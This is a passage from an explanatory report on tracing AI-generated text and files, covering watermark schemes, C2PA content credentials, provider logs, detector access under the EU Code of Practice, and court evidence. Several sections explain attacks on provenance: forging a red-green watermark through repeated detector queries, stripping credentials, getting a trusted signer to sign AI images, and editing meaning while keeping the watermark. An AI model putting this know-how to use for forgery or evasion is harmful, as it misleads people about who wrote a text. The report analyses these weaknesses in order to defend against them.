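One signature takes about 7,700 tokens, or almost 6,000 English words. Our passage has room for about 39 of the 768 bits. The scheme also assumes that every block leaves the model some choice. After "the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word will almost certainly be "Rex", so redrawing is unlikely to change the bit. The later journal version, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, therefore adds an error-correcting code, which lets the reader reconstruct the signature even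 if some bits are wrong. The code adds bits, so the signature needs more text at the same block size. The researchers ran the original scheme on open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters and found that it preserved text quality.

The signature covers only the opening stretch of the text, not the thousands of tokens that encode it, so its protection against forgery is narrower than the word "signature" suggests. Fairoze and colleagues prove that a forger must copy a run of tokens from genuine output, and that the provider can make the required run longer. The rest of the text could say something else, as long as each block still encoded the right bit. Edits to genuine output can also prevent detection, which is guaranteed only if a long run of tokens survives unchanged.

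### Signatures that tolerate some changes

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* goes further towards reconciling the two aims. Its test should accept texts close to something the model wrote and reject all others, even if a forger has seen many outputs and holds the public key. The main component is a hash that, unlike an ordinary one, lets a program work out from the hashes of two texts of equal length whether they differ in more than a set share of positions.

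The model writes in blocks, $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and so on. After each block the software computes its special hash $h(y_t)$, signs that hash and hides both in the wording of the next block:

$$y_{t+1} \ \text{contains} \ \big(h(y_t),\ \mathrm{Sign}(h(y_t))\big)$$

To check a text, the reader extracts the hidden message from one block, verifies the signature and uses the hash to test whether the previous block is close enough to the one the provider signed. A forger has no signature for an invented block, and a signature copied from elsewhere fails the closeness test. The blocks form a chain, so the text that encodes one signature is itself signed in the next block. Only the last block is unsigned, so an added ending is a weak point here as well.

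The hash also lets a reader reconstruct the original text. In our example, the test would accept the passage with "Always double the dose", since one changed word is within the limit, but the reader could recover the signed block and see that the model had written "Never". This is a better defense against piggyback spoofing than only reporting that the text was tampered with, because it shows exactly what changed and doesn't depend on the provider's logs.

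The watermark is undetectable: nobody without the keys can efficiently distinguish marked output from ordinary output, however many responses they collect. This removes the repeated preferences that DITTO learns. The proofs rely on standard assumptions about signatures and hashes, plus further cryptographic assumptions for hiding the messages. Reliable detection requires fairly unpredictable text, but resistance to forgery doesn't. With predictable text, the provider may therefore fail to detect its own output, but it won't be blamed for someone else's.

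The tolerance covers only substitutions. If somebody deletes a word, everything after it shifts and the comparison fails, although the researchers believe a version that handles insertions and deletions is feasible. The variant that anyone can check tolerates a smaller share of changes than the one only the provider can check, and that share shrinks as the blocks get longer.

This construction is theoretical, with no tests on a real model. A rough calculation suggests it won't help with short posts. Even if the model could hide one bit in every token, ten times as many as in the 2023 scheme, a 768-bit signature would fill a block of 768 tokens. A reader would need at least two blocks to check the text, or more than 1,500 tokens, and the special hash would add to that. Our passage would need to be about four times as long.

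### When a copy inherits the watermark

A text from another model can also pass the detector when nobody has forged the watermark. Companies and hobbyists often train models on the output of stronger ones, and Sander and colleagues found that a model trained this way can inherit the stronger model's watermark. Developers sometimes build watermarks into a model's weights on purpose, but this inheritance is unintended.

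The DITTO experiments included small models that had only been through this training, with no step to amplify the pattern. For the red-green watermark, the detector flagged 34 to 93 percent of their texts. For SynthID-Text, it flagged 38 to 43 percent of their creative writing but only 11 to 18 percent of their book reports, compared with 7 to 9 percent before training. Huang and colleagues tested models trained on 10,000 outputs with the distortion-free PF watermark, and its detector flagged their texts less than 10 percent of the time. Training therefore sometimes leaves only a faint trace of the watermark, but a provider can't rely on that.

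Suppose the person who posted our passage generated it with a small model on a laptop, whose developer had trained it on a chatbot's responses. The detector finds the chatbot's watermark in the passage, so the chatbot's provider wrongly concludes that the chatbot wrote it, even though no one acted dishonestly.

If the poster can name the model, the provider can test whether it is a copy by running the detector on a few hundred texts generated with it. A copy might pass 40 percent of the time, far more than the 1 percent expected of an unrelated model. With an unforgeable watermark, a copy's text would pass only if it closely repeated something the original model had written.

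## Attaching signed credentials to documents

Chatbots also produce files, such as reports and pictures. A provider can attach a content credential to a file, as data that readers don't normally see. The credential is a signed record of which tool made the file and what the tool did. Anthropic and OpenAI both follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers and news organisations also use. One program can therefore check files from many companies, whereas each provider's watermark needs its own detector.

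### What a credential contains

In version 2.3 of the standard (C2PA, 2026), a credential starts with statements about the file, called assertions. One of them lists what the software did, and it has to include either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for an existing one. An AI tool should record "created" when it writes a report from scratch and "opened" when it polishes a user's draft, a distinction that a watermark can't make. An assertion can also apply to part of a file. In one of the specification's examples, a range of text in a Word document has the description "AI assistant edited content".

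Another assertion contains a hash of the file, which ties the credential to that file. The hash can't cover the credential that contains it, so the assertion also gives the range of bytes to leave out. In the specification's example, this range is 4,213 bytes long.

The software then lists the assertions in a short record called the claim, with a hash of each one, and signs the claim. This also protects the file, because anyone who changes it has to update the file's hash in the assertion to match. That changes the assertion's own hash in the claim, so the signature is no longer valid.

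A reader also needs to know who signed the credential, so it includes a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named holder. A checker accepts the certificate if it can be traced through its issuer to an entry on a trust list. C2PA's own list covers certificates for hardware and software, so a credential normally identifies the AI tool and not the person who used it. Users can add other lists. C2PA also had an interim list, which it planned to freeze on 1 January 2026, according to Quinn's (2025) presentation for the press standards body IPTC. Checkers that use different lists can give different results for the same file.

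Certificates usually expire long before disputes about a document end. The software can therefore have an independent authority sign a time-stamp for the signature. Someone checking the file in 2030 can then establish that the tool signed it while its certificate was valid. Without a time-stamp, the credential fails the check as soon as the certificate expires. The time-stamp also gives a date, which Anthropic's watermark doesn't, but it is the date of signing. If a user had a chatbot write a passage in October and exported it as a file in November, the time-stamp would show the November date.

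### Checking a PDF report

Suppose an AI tool writes a report that includes our 300-word passage, saves it as a PDF and signs it. Someone who receives the PDF uploads it to a checker, which does the following:

1. It finds the credential in the PDF and reads the claim.
2. It checks the time-stamp and follows the certificate back to the trust list.
3. It looks for evidence that the issuer has revoked the certificate.
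4. It checks the signature on the claim, using the public key in the certificate.
5. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim.
6. It hashes the PDF, apart from the excluded bytes, and compares the result with the hash in the credential.

If every step succeeds, the recipient knows that the tool named in the certificate signed exactly this file.

The recipient opens the PDF in an ordinary editor, changes a dose from 50 milligrams to 500 and saves it. If the editor leaves the credential in place, the first five steps still succeed because nobody has touched the claim or the assertions, but the last step fails. The specification notes that a checker can't tell from this whether somebody changed the file or attached the wrong credential. Correcting a typo would give the same result.

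Some editors save changes by adding them to the end of a PDF without changing the original bytes. An investigator should then be able to remove the addition, check the original and see what changed. An editor that supports C2PA can also check the earlier version's credential, record the result and add its own credential, which refers to the earlier version as an "ingredient". The reader then sees that an AI tool created the document and that another program changed it.

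If a recipient copies a passage from a PDF into an email or onto a website, the signed credential stays in the PDF, so the copied text has no credential to check. Attaching the PDF to the email would preserve the credential.

### Credentials in plain text

C2PA has tried to solve this problem by hiding the credential among the characters of the text. Version 2.3 of its specification was the first to support this method in detail, and version 2.4, which imgkey's *Specifications index* listed as current in May 2026, keeps it.

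The method for attaching credentials to plain text relies on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally follow another character and choose between its forms, such as a black-and-white heart or a coloured one. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library from the company that wrote this part of the C2PA standard, converts the credential byte by byte. It then adds the invisible string to the end of the text, after a marker that lets checkers recognise it. A credential of 4,213 bytes becomes 4,213 invisible characters, more than twice the length of a passage with about 1,800 visible characters.

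According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library for the same method, the software removes the invisible string and normalises the remaining text before hashing it. Normalising gives a single form to characters that can be encoded in more than one way, such as "é", which can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent.

If someone copies the whole passage into an email, the credential goes with it and still matches. Partial copies can't be verified. A copy without the last sentence will usually lack the credential, which sits at the end. A copy of only the last sentence may include the credential, but the hash won't match. If someone pastes two signed answers into one document, Encypher's library finds two credentials and reports an error.

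Retyping the passage removes the credential, and so does printing and scanning it, because the scanning software reads only the visible letters. Programs that clean up text often delete invisible characters, as do many web forms, and the person posting the text may never know it had a credential. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, point out that the method also breaks Unicode's rules, which allow variation selectors only in specified combinations. They consider it unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. But a program that deletes misplaced selectors is arguably correcting the text, so providers can't rely on other software to preserve the credential.

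For source code and web pages, version 2.4 also lets software put the credential, or a link to it, in a comment or in the page's header. These methods are sturdier as long as people pass on the whole file. A link works only while someone keeps the credential online.

### Which files have credentials

Anthropic attaches credentials to files that Claude generates in supported formats, such as PNG and JPEG. In August, PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reported that SVG, a format for drawings, was also supported. Anthropic adds credentials only on platforms where Claude can create files, including Anthropic's apps, its API, and Microsoft Foundry. Text in a chat gets only the watermark, so our passage has no credential if Claude wrote it in a chat.

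According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, images from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API have both a credential and an invisible SynthID watermark, while audio has only the watermark. The page lists no signal for documents. Neither company names PDF among the files it signs, so a PDF report without a credential could easily have come from either.

OpenAI warns that its checker may find no signal in a file that came from OpenAI, because the file may be older than the company's marking system, come from an unsupported product, or have lost its metadata during an upload or conversion. Anthropic offers a free checker for credentials that Claude issued and gives a similar warning, which also mentions screenshots and re-saving. Since each checker looks only for its own company's signals, a file in which neither finds a signal may also come from a third company's model.

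A valid credential doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because people often use Claude just to convert files, as Anthropic points out. If a user gives an AI tool 300 words of their own and asks for them back as a signed document, the tool will attach a genuine credential to text it didn't write. The record will be accurate if it lists the user's text as an ingredient, but misleading if it lists only a "created" action.

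### The camera that signed a flying pug

A forger can get a false credential without stealing a key by getting the key's owner to sign the wrong thing. The best-documented case involves the Nikon Z6 III, a camera that could sign photographs. In September 2025, a photographer known as Horshack found a way around this feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explained that the flaw was in multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture.

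Horshack first got the Nikon Z6 III to sign a photo of a screenshot. Later that month, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he generated an image of a pug flying an airplane, converted it to Nikon's raw photo format and used multiple-exposure mode to get an exact digital copy signed. The copy passed validation with a genuine signature and no stolen key, even though the image had never been a photograph.

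Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. According to Nikon's manual, a camera that hasn't been connected will still display a revoked certificate as valid.

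Revoking certificates was supposed to protect other people from the false images, but online checkers kept accepting them. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that the checkers didn't check by default whether the issuer had revoked a certificate, and that Nikon couldn't change this. The specification makes this online check optional, partly for privacy, because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A checker that skips the query reports this as information, not as a failure.

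Even a verifier that checks whether a signing certificate has been revoked will accept a signature if a trusted time-stamp shows that it is older than the revocation. This rule keeps honest photographers' earlier pictures valid, but it would also protect a forgery made a week before the revocation. AIRP, the proposal for signing chatbot responses, instead rejects everything signed with a compromised key.

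An AI provider faces the same risk if its tool signs whatever a user gets it to save. The provider should sign only assertions its software can confirm, and find out how existing checkers treat revoked certificates before it has to revoke one.

### Removing a credential and adding a false one

A student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote a document only has to remove the credential. This doesn't require a key or certificate. Exporting the file in another format is often enough, and the result looks like a file that never had a credential.

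Falsely attributing a file to a provider is much harder, because the forger has to add a credential that leads back to that provider. Anyone can create a certificate in the provider's name and sign a file with the matching key. The signature will be mathematically correct, but the certificate won't lead to a trust list, so a checker that follows the standard will reject it as untrusted. A reader or a badly designed checker that looks only at the name could still be fooled. The standard even allows a certificate to include a logo for checkers to display.

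A forger can also remove an AI tool's credential and get different software that has its own certificate to sign the file. If that software is on the trust list, the file will pass every check, and nothing in it will identify the AI tool. Horshack's trick shows how an AI image could get a camera's credential this way. Readers should therefore look at who signed a file and what assertions it contains, as well as whether it passes the checks.

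### The gap between credentials and watermarks

Puccetti warns that even when a text has both a credential and a watermark, an attacker can remove the credential and then edit the text. Suppose the signed PDF contains our passage with the advice "Never double the dose". The attacker copies the passage, changes "Never" to "Always" and posts it. Copying removes the credential, including the hash that would have exposed the change. Changing one word barely weakens the watermark, so the provider's detector still attributes the passage to its model.

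| Credential | Watermark | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, and the hash matches | Found | The tool signed this exact file, and its model probably chose most of the words |
| Trusted signer, but the hash doesn't match | Found | Someone changed the file, or the credential belongs to another one |
| Trusted, and the hash matches | Not found | The tool signed this file, but the text may be short, echoed or from an unmarked model |
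| Missing | Found | The model probably chose most of the words, but someone may have changed the meaning |
| Missing | Not found | Almost nothing |

The attacker's post belongs in the fourth row, along with every honest quotation pasted from a signed file. Honest copies usually lose their credentials, so a missing credential isn't a warning sign, and Puccetti's objection holds for text that people post online.

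The combination does help if someone still has the signed PDF. The provider or another recipient can publish it, and its hash and time-stamp will show that the report read "Never" before the post appeared. This fails if the attacker asked for the report and has the only copy, unless the provider can find the original response in its logs.

C2PA addresses lost credentials by storing copies in a searchable repository. An invisible watermark can contain a reference to the right entry, which works well for images, but Anthropic's text watermark contains no such reference. A provider could instead search the repository for runs of words shared with the passage, but that would amount to a log lookup. If the search found the credential, its hash wouldn't match the altered passage, which would show that something had changed but not what. A fragile watermark like the one in Cocktail can also show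 that a passage has changed, using only the posted words.

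## Letting outsiders check the result

Anyone with the right software can check the credential in a signed PDF. But if someone copies the words into a post, only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can test them for a watermark. The provider is rarely neutral in a dispute over whether its model wrote a text, so outsiders need to know how much each kind of evidence depends on the provider's honesty.

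| Evidence | Who can check it | What the outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed response or content credential | Anyone with the public key | The provider guards its key and signs only what its tools produce |
| Notarised record of the web connection | Anyone with the notary's public key | The notary did not help the user cheat |
| Log search | The provider | The log is complete, and the provider reports the result truthfully |
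| Secret-key watermark | Whoever holds the key | The key holder used the right key and reports the result truthfully |

Outsiders can check a signature without further help from the provider, as long as someone has kept the public key. Publicly detectable watermarks would let them check plain text too, but existing designs need far more than the 400 tokens in our passage. For an unsigned post, outsiders have to trust what the provider tells them.

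### Why providers restrict their detectors

Keeping the key secret doesn't fully protect a watermark, because a forger can also learn from the detector's answers.

Suppose a forger writes 400 tokens and submits them to a detector that returns a score for the red-green watermark. About 200 tokens will be green by chance. The forger swaps one word for a synonym and resubmits the text, keeping the new word only if the score rises. Each swap redraws the colour of the new token and the one after it, so an attempt gains 0.375 green tokens on average. The forger needs 50 more green tokens to reach a $z$ of 5, which takes about 130 queries if every word has a usable synonym.

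A detector that answers only yes or no reveals less to a forger than one that gives a score, because most word swaps don't change the answer. A forger can get around this by changing words in genuine output until the answer flips. The text is then near the threshold, where a single word can decide the result. The score that an accused person needs is therefore also the most useful information for a forger. The EU's *Code of Practice* encourages providers to limit how many queries a user can send, which slows forgers down.

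Providers also worry that detectors will make mistakes. According to Rijo, OpenAI cited "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" when it kept its text detector off the public web. A false positive can put an honest student under suspicion, and light editing makes missed watermarks more common. The Chinese newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports that swapping a tenth of the words for synonyms lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's watermark on 400-token texts from 92 to 66 percent. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told the newspaper that a watermark is a lead for tracing a text and can't show how much of it a person wrote.

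Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the first watermarks for language models, was "gratified" that the EU's law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools, according to *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026). Restricting access to detectors also means that a university may be able to use one while the student it accuses has no way to repeat the test.

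### Who can use the text detectors

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access through a form. Anthropic also gives access to some companies that must check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act, and it plans to widen access.

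On 5 October 2026, OpenAI began taking applications for access to its text detector. Researchers and expert organisations can apply, and OpenAI decides case by case. Anyone can use its image and audio checks, and developers can build them into their own software through OpenAI's verification API. The text detector doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations.

### What the EU Code requires of detectors

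Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the Commission's page on the *Code of Practice*, but it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Code has since been formally assessed as adequate for this purpose.

Signatories must offer a free detector and open it to the general public if the public may come across the content. The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, meaning text outside a file, because detectors for them may give misleading results. A signatory can limit such a detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, but must then admit authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. Anthropic's list closely matches these groups. The exception is supposed to end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

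A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, but it can never charge the expert groups or cap their queries. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, providers must also host the detector in the EU or let people run it locally.

Disputes can arise years after a model wrote a text, and the Code allows for this. A provider that replaces its detector has to make sure the new one still recognises the old marks. If it shuts down without a replacement, it has to hand the detector to the authorities.

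Users can also ask for a signed copy of the result, which must contain at least a hash of the submitted text, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. A newspaper with access to the detector could publish this file next to our passage. Readers could then hash the passage to confirm that the result belongs to it, and the provider could no longer deny having given that answer. The signature doesn't show that the answer is correct, though, and the Code doesn't require the file to include the score or the false positive rate. The accused student should ask the university for the signed file and the provider for both numbers.

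### One place to ask

Someone who finds our passage may not know which company's model to suspect, and each watermark needs its own detector. The Code therefore requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can choose one or more of four routes:

1. A standard access method, through which any checking tool can send a text to the right detectors and interpret their answers.
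2. A publicly readable signpost in the content that tells people which detector to use.
3. A shared detector run by a group of signatories, which others can join.
4. Another solution that works comparably well.

A signpost suits images better than short texts. In plain text, it would have to be a second watermark that anyone can read, and both watermarks would have to share the few places where the model can choose its words freely. A forged signpost would do little harm, since it would only lead the reader to a detector that finds nothing. If someone erased the signpost, the reader would have to try every detector.

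Puccetti's study for the Commission describes a centralised verifier, which is close to the standard access method. A trusted authority would run a website where anyone could submit a text. The site would first look for signed metadata and, if it was authentic, show its contents. Otherwise, the site would send the text to every provider that had chosen to take part, and each would run its own detector and return an answer.

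Participants in the study's workshop thought a single standard might demand too much of providers, so Puccetti also describes a decentralised version, in which several trusted third parties run such sites and an authority decides who qualifies. Providers would have more freedom, but each site might cover only some providers, so a reader might have to visit several.

Both versions make a false accusation more likely unless the detectors become stricter. If 20 providers each test a human-written text at a 1 percent false positive rate, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags it is

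$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

To bring the combined false positive rate back to 1 percent, each detector would need a rate of about 0.05 percent and would miss more marked texts. The site should therefore report how many detectors it consulted and name the provider that returned a match, because the reader still has to trust that provider.

### A log that the provider can't quietly change

A provider could make its log searches more trustworthy by publishing a fingerprint of the log before any dispute arises. Each entry in this committed log is the hash of a normalised response. The provider sorts the hashes and joins them in a hash tree, like the one used to quote a single sentence from a signed response.

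Suppose the log for 14 November has eight entries. Real hashes have 77 or so digits, but three are enough to show the idea:

$$112,\ 245,\ 318,\ 467,\ 530,\ 688,\ 791,\ 904$$

Hashing them in pairs, as before, gives the root, $R$:

$$a = H(112 \,\|\, 245), \quad b = H(318 \,\|\, 467), \quad c = H(530 \,\|\, 688), \quad d = H(791 \,\|\, 904)$$

$$R = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

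The provider publishes $R$ at the end of the day. If our passage has the hash 467, the provider can later prove that it is in the log by supplying 318, $a$ and $H(c \,\|\, d)$. The reader hashes the passage, joins the hash with 318 to get $b$, joins $a$ with $b$, and joins the result with $H(c \,\|\, d)$. If this gives the published root $R$, the entry was in the log on 14 November.

Now suppose our passage has the hash 500. The provider proves that 467 and 530 are both in the log, and the reader can see from the order of the joins that they are the fourth and fifth entries. If the log is sorted, 500 would have to come between them, so it isn't there. But a dishonest provider could put 500 at the end, and this proof wouldn't reveal it. A sparse tree, which is enormous and almost empty, prevents this by giving every possible hash a fixed place. The provider then proves that the place for 500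 is empty.

At a billion responses a day, a presence proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Building the tree takes about two billion hash computations, or under 20 minutes on a processor core that computes two million hashes a second. But an absence proof from this log shows only that no logged response was identical to the passage. To cover excerpts, the provider could also log the winnowed hashes, about 20 for each response. Proving that all 16 of the passage's winnowed hashes are absent would take about 18 kilobytes.

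The provider must also show everyone the same root. Otherwise it could keep one log for regulators and another for journalists. To prevent this, it can have independent witnesses sign each root, or print the root somewhere hard to change, such as a newspaper. If each day's root includes the previous day's, nobody can alter an old entry without changing every later root.

None of this reveals a response that the provider never logged. The root fixes the list the provider made but doesn't show whether that list was complete. A provider that leaves out a dangerous answer can give a valid proof that the answer isn't in the log. One remedy is for the provider to send each user a signed receipt promising to log the response. If the response is missing from the log, the receipt exposes the omission, but only if the user has kept it and is willing to come forward.

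Once the provider has committed to the log, it can't alter the logged responses, delete one after a scandal, or insert one to frame a user. A committed log would also limit the damage from a stolen signing key, because the thief's backdated signatures would have no entries under the old roots.

Web browsers already rely on a similar system. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google's websites. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public append-only logs, and since 2018 Chrome has required evidence that new certificates are in them. Website owners can check these logs for certificates they never requested. Chatbot conversations are private, so users could check only their own entries in a log of model output. WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys is a closer model, since WhatsApp publishes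 commitments to the directory without publishing its contents. No provider appears to do this for its model's text.

### Proving the detector's answer without revealing the key

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a watermark, the secret is the key $K$. The provider first publishes a commitment $C$, which is a hash of the key and a random salt $t$. When someone submits our passage, the provider returns the score $s$ and a proof that it knows some $K$ and $t$ for which

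$$\mathrm{SHA256}(K \,\|\, t) = C \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Detect}(K, \text{passage}) = s$$

The detector's program is public, so the reader knows that the provider ran this program, with the committed key, on this passage.

The provider must commit to the key in advance. Otherwise, it could disown a marked text by running the detector with a random key, which would almost certainly find no watermark. It could also claim a human text by trying thousands of keys until one gave a high score.

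The provider could also commit to a key that its model has never used. Outsiders can test for this by collecting some responses from the chatbot and asking the provider to prove the score of each one. If the scores are high, the model used the committed key, at least for those responses.

To build the proof, the provider turns the detector's calculation into a long list of simple equations, most of which come from the pseudorandom function. One SHA-256 computation takes almost 30,000 equations, so a red-green test of our 400 tokens would need about 12 million. Hash functions designed for such proofs need only a few hundred equations each, which brings the total down to roughly 100,000. A machine that handles a million equations a second would take 12 seconds with SHA-256 and a tenth of a second with one of these functions. The provider has to choose the function before the model writes anything,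 because the detector must use the same one. With the most compact methods, the proof is a few hundred bytes long and the reader can check it in milliseconds.

*PVMark* (2025) describes working prototypes that produce such proofs for three existing watermarking schemes. Proving the result of a detector like TextSeal's would take much more computation, because it also runs a small language model over the text. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. No provider appears to offer such proofs.

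A proof shows only that the provider calculated the score correctly. A forged watermark would get a high score and a valid proof. Each answer still helps a forger, so the provider would have to keep limiting queries.

### Letting someone else run the detector

Trusted hardware, which can sign a model's responses, could also run a detector. The provider would load the key into the isolated part of the chip, and the chip would sign each result together with the program's hash and a commitment to the key. This adds little computation, since detecting most watermarks takes only a few thousand hashes. A regulator could keep the machine in its own building without learning the key. Like hardware that signs responses, the machine would be vulnerable to physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

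An independent auditor can test a provider's detector without special hardware by collecting 200 passages from the chatbot through ordinary accounts, mixing them with 200 human-written ones and sending them all to the detector. If OpenAI's published rates for 400-token texts hold, the detector should flag about 190 of the chatbot's passages and two of the human-written ones.

A provider could pass this test and still lie about one famous passage, because it would recognise that passage when somebody submitted it. The auditor would therefore need the key or direct use of the detector. The Code already partly provides for this, since signatories must give market surveillance authorities access to their detectors on a reasoned request. But every additional key holder is another possible source of a leak.

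### Provider records in court

In a US federal court, whoever offers a document has to show that it is what they say it is. For a company's records, the custodian (the employee responsible for them) can certify, instead of testifying, that the company made them at or near the time of the events and keeps such records routinely. Since 2017, the rules have also accepted a qualified person's certificate that an electronic process produces accurate results, or that a digital copy matches the original, usually because the two have the same hash.

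Such a certificate doesn't prove everything in the record. In *United States v. Browne*, a 2016 child abuse case, prosecutors offered logs of Facebook chats with a certificate from the company's records custodian. The appeals court held that the certificate could show that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but not who had written them, since Facebook doesn't verify who is typing. The court still upheld the conviction because the victims' testimony and Browne's own statements linked him to the chats.

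The same reasoning would apply to the user's half of a chatbot conversation. The model's replies are different because the provider's own system produced them. A custodian could certify that the server sent our passage to a particular account at 3:40 pm on 14 November. The certificate wouldn't show who was using the account, and the court would need the prompts to see whether the user had supplied the passage.

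A watermark result is harder to present in court than a record of an event, because it is an inference from a statistical test. The side that relies on it would normally call an expert, and the judge can consider the test's known error rate when deciding whether to admit the testimony. The other side will want its own expert to repeat the test. If the provider refuses access, the court can order it to cooperate and forbid the experts to disclose the watermark key.

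In the EU, a company can sign a document with a qualified electronic seal, which requires a certificate from a supervised trust service. Courts then presume that the document is unaltered and came from that company. A provider could seal its detection results this way, although the Code asks only for an ordinary digital signature. The presumption would cover the file's origin, but the parties could still dispute whether the detector was right.

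## Showing that a text did not come from the model

A provider can confirm that its model wrote our 300-word passage with one good piece of evidence, such as a log entry. Showing that the model did not write it is harder, because the provider has to rule out every conversation in which the model could have produced those words. That takes either a complete record of the model's output or a test that almost never fails to detect that output.

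If $b$ is the probability before the test that the model wrote the text, $t$ the test's detection rate and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{from the model} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{b(1-t)}{b(1-t) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

A positive result is convincing when $f$ is low, while a negative result is convincing when $t$ is high. Suppose a test never flags text from other sources but flags only a tenth of the model's own. If the prior probability that a text came from the model is 50 percent, a flag would prove that it did, but the absence of a flag would lower the probability only to 47 percent.

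One provider's negative result doesn't show whether another company's model wrote the text, so it gives no support to the claim that a person wrote it. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that a student can have a second AI reword watermarked text, or use a service that adds no watermark.

### Missing signatures and credentials

Providers don't yet sign their chatbots' responses in a form that outsiders can check, so the lack of a signature on our passage is not evidence either way. If a provider did sign every response, a missing signature would be evidence against a text's authenticity only if the person presenting the text could be expected to have kept the signature. A person who accuses a chatbot of giving dangerous advice has a strong reason to produce the signed record. If 90 percent of honest accusers would do so, a missing record lowers the probability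 that the text is genuine from 50 percent to 9 percent. But if strangers have been reposting the passage for a week, perhaps 2 percent of genuine copies would still come with the record, and its absence lowers the probability only to 49.5 percent.

A missing content credential is even weaker evidence. Text in a chat window never had one, and files lose theirs easily. OpenAI's image checker also returns "not_detected" when an image has no credential, one from another company, or an OpenAI credential that is no longer valid. Investigators should read the separate field that shows whether the credential is invalid or absent, because an invalid credential is at least a reason to look for the original file. The checker leaves out any test that doesn't apply to the file, so "not_detected" always means that a test ran.

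### When the detector finds no watermark

The table applies the formula to watermark detection, assuming an even prior and a 1 percent false positive rate. The detection rates are OpenAI's, as reported by Rijo and, for the synonym test, by the Chinese press.

| Passage | Detection rate | Probability that the model wrote it if the detector finds no mark |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 5% |
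| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 17% |
| 400 tokens, a tenth of the words replaced by synonyms | 66% | 26% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 46% |

A negative result is good evidence for the provider if nobody has edited our passage, but it is nearly worthless if somebody has changed a quarter of the words. The provider usually can't tell which happened. If it puts the chance of such heavy editing at 30 percent, the average detection rate is about 72 percent, and a negative result leaves a 22 percent chance that the model wrote the original. About seven in eight of the missed passages would be edited, so a longer passage or a better detector of unedited text would hardly help.

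The same problem arises if the provider marks only some of its output. ChatGPT's text outside the EU, for example, has no watermark by default. If a provider marks a fifth of a chatbot's responses, an unedited 400-token passage that tests negative still has a 45 percent chance of having come from the chatbot.

A score can support a stronger denial than a yes-or-no answer can. Suppose, as before, that marked passages of this length score a $z$ of about 5, give or take 1, on the red-green test, while unmarked ones score about 0. A score of exactly 0 is about 270,000 times as common among unmarked passages as among marked ones. But if edits to a quarter of the words lower the average for marked passages to 1.2, a score of 0 is only about twice as common among unmarked ones.

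If a provider flags only scores above 5, to avoid false accusations, it will miss half of its own unedited passages, and a result of "no watermark found" would leave a one in three chance that the text came from the model. Two cutoffs would work better. The detector could report a watermark above 5, no watermark below 1, and an inconclusive result in between. It would still report no watermark for about 84 percent of unmarked passages, but for almost no unedited marked ones.

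Even a reliable negative doesn't rule out that the model proofread the text, since light corrections leave hardly any watermark.

### When the logs contain no match

A search for an exact passage almost never misses a response that is in the log. Finding nothing is strong evidence against the claim if the provider has kept every response from the period, the search covers every product that uses the model, and the post quotes the text exactly and gives the right date. The next table shows how such a search changes a prior of 50 percent when only one of these four conditions fails. The 80 percent rate is roughly what Krishna and colleagues measured for reworded Wikipedia-style text among 15 million stored responses. The other rates are invented for illustration.

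| Situation | Chance that the search finds a genuine passage | Probability that the passage is genuine after no match |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 99% | 1% |
| The provider has deleted 70% of that day's responses | 30% | 41% |
| The search leaves out products that send 40% of responses | 60% | 29% |
| Somebody reworded the passage | 80% | 17% |
| Half of such posts give the wrong date | 50% | 33% |

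Deletion is the biggest obstacle to showing that a text did not come from the model. If a poster says they erased the conversation, the provider can check this as long as it records when users delete conversations, even if it keeps none of the text. The provider should also preserve its logs as soon as a dispute starts.

A provider can easily overlook some of the products a text may have come from. A post that says "ChatGPT told me" may come from another company's app that uses OpenAI's models through the API. In voice mode the model speaks, so the quotation is whatever the user or transcription software wrote down.

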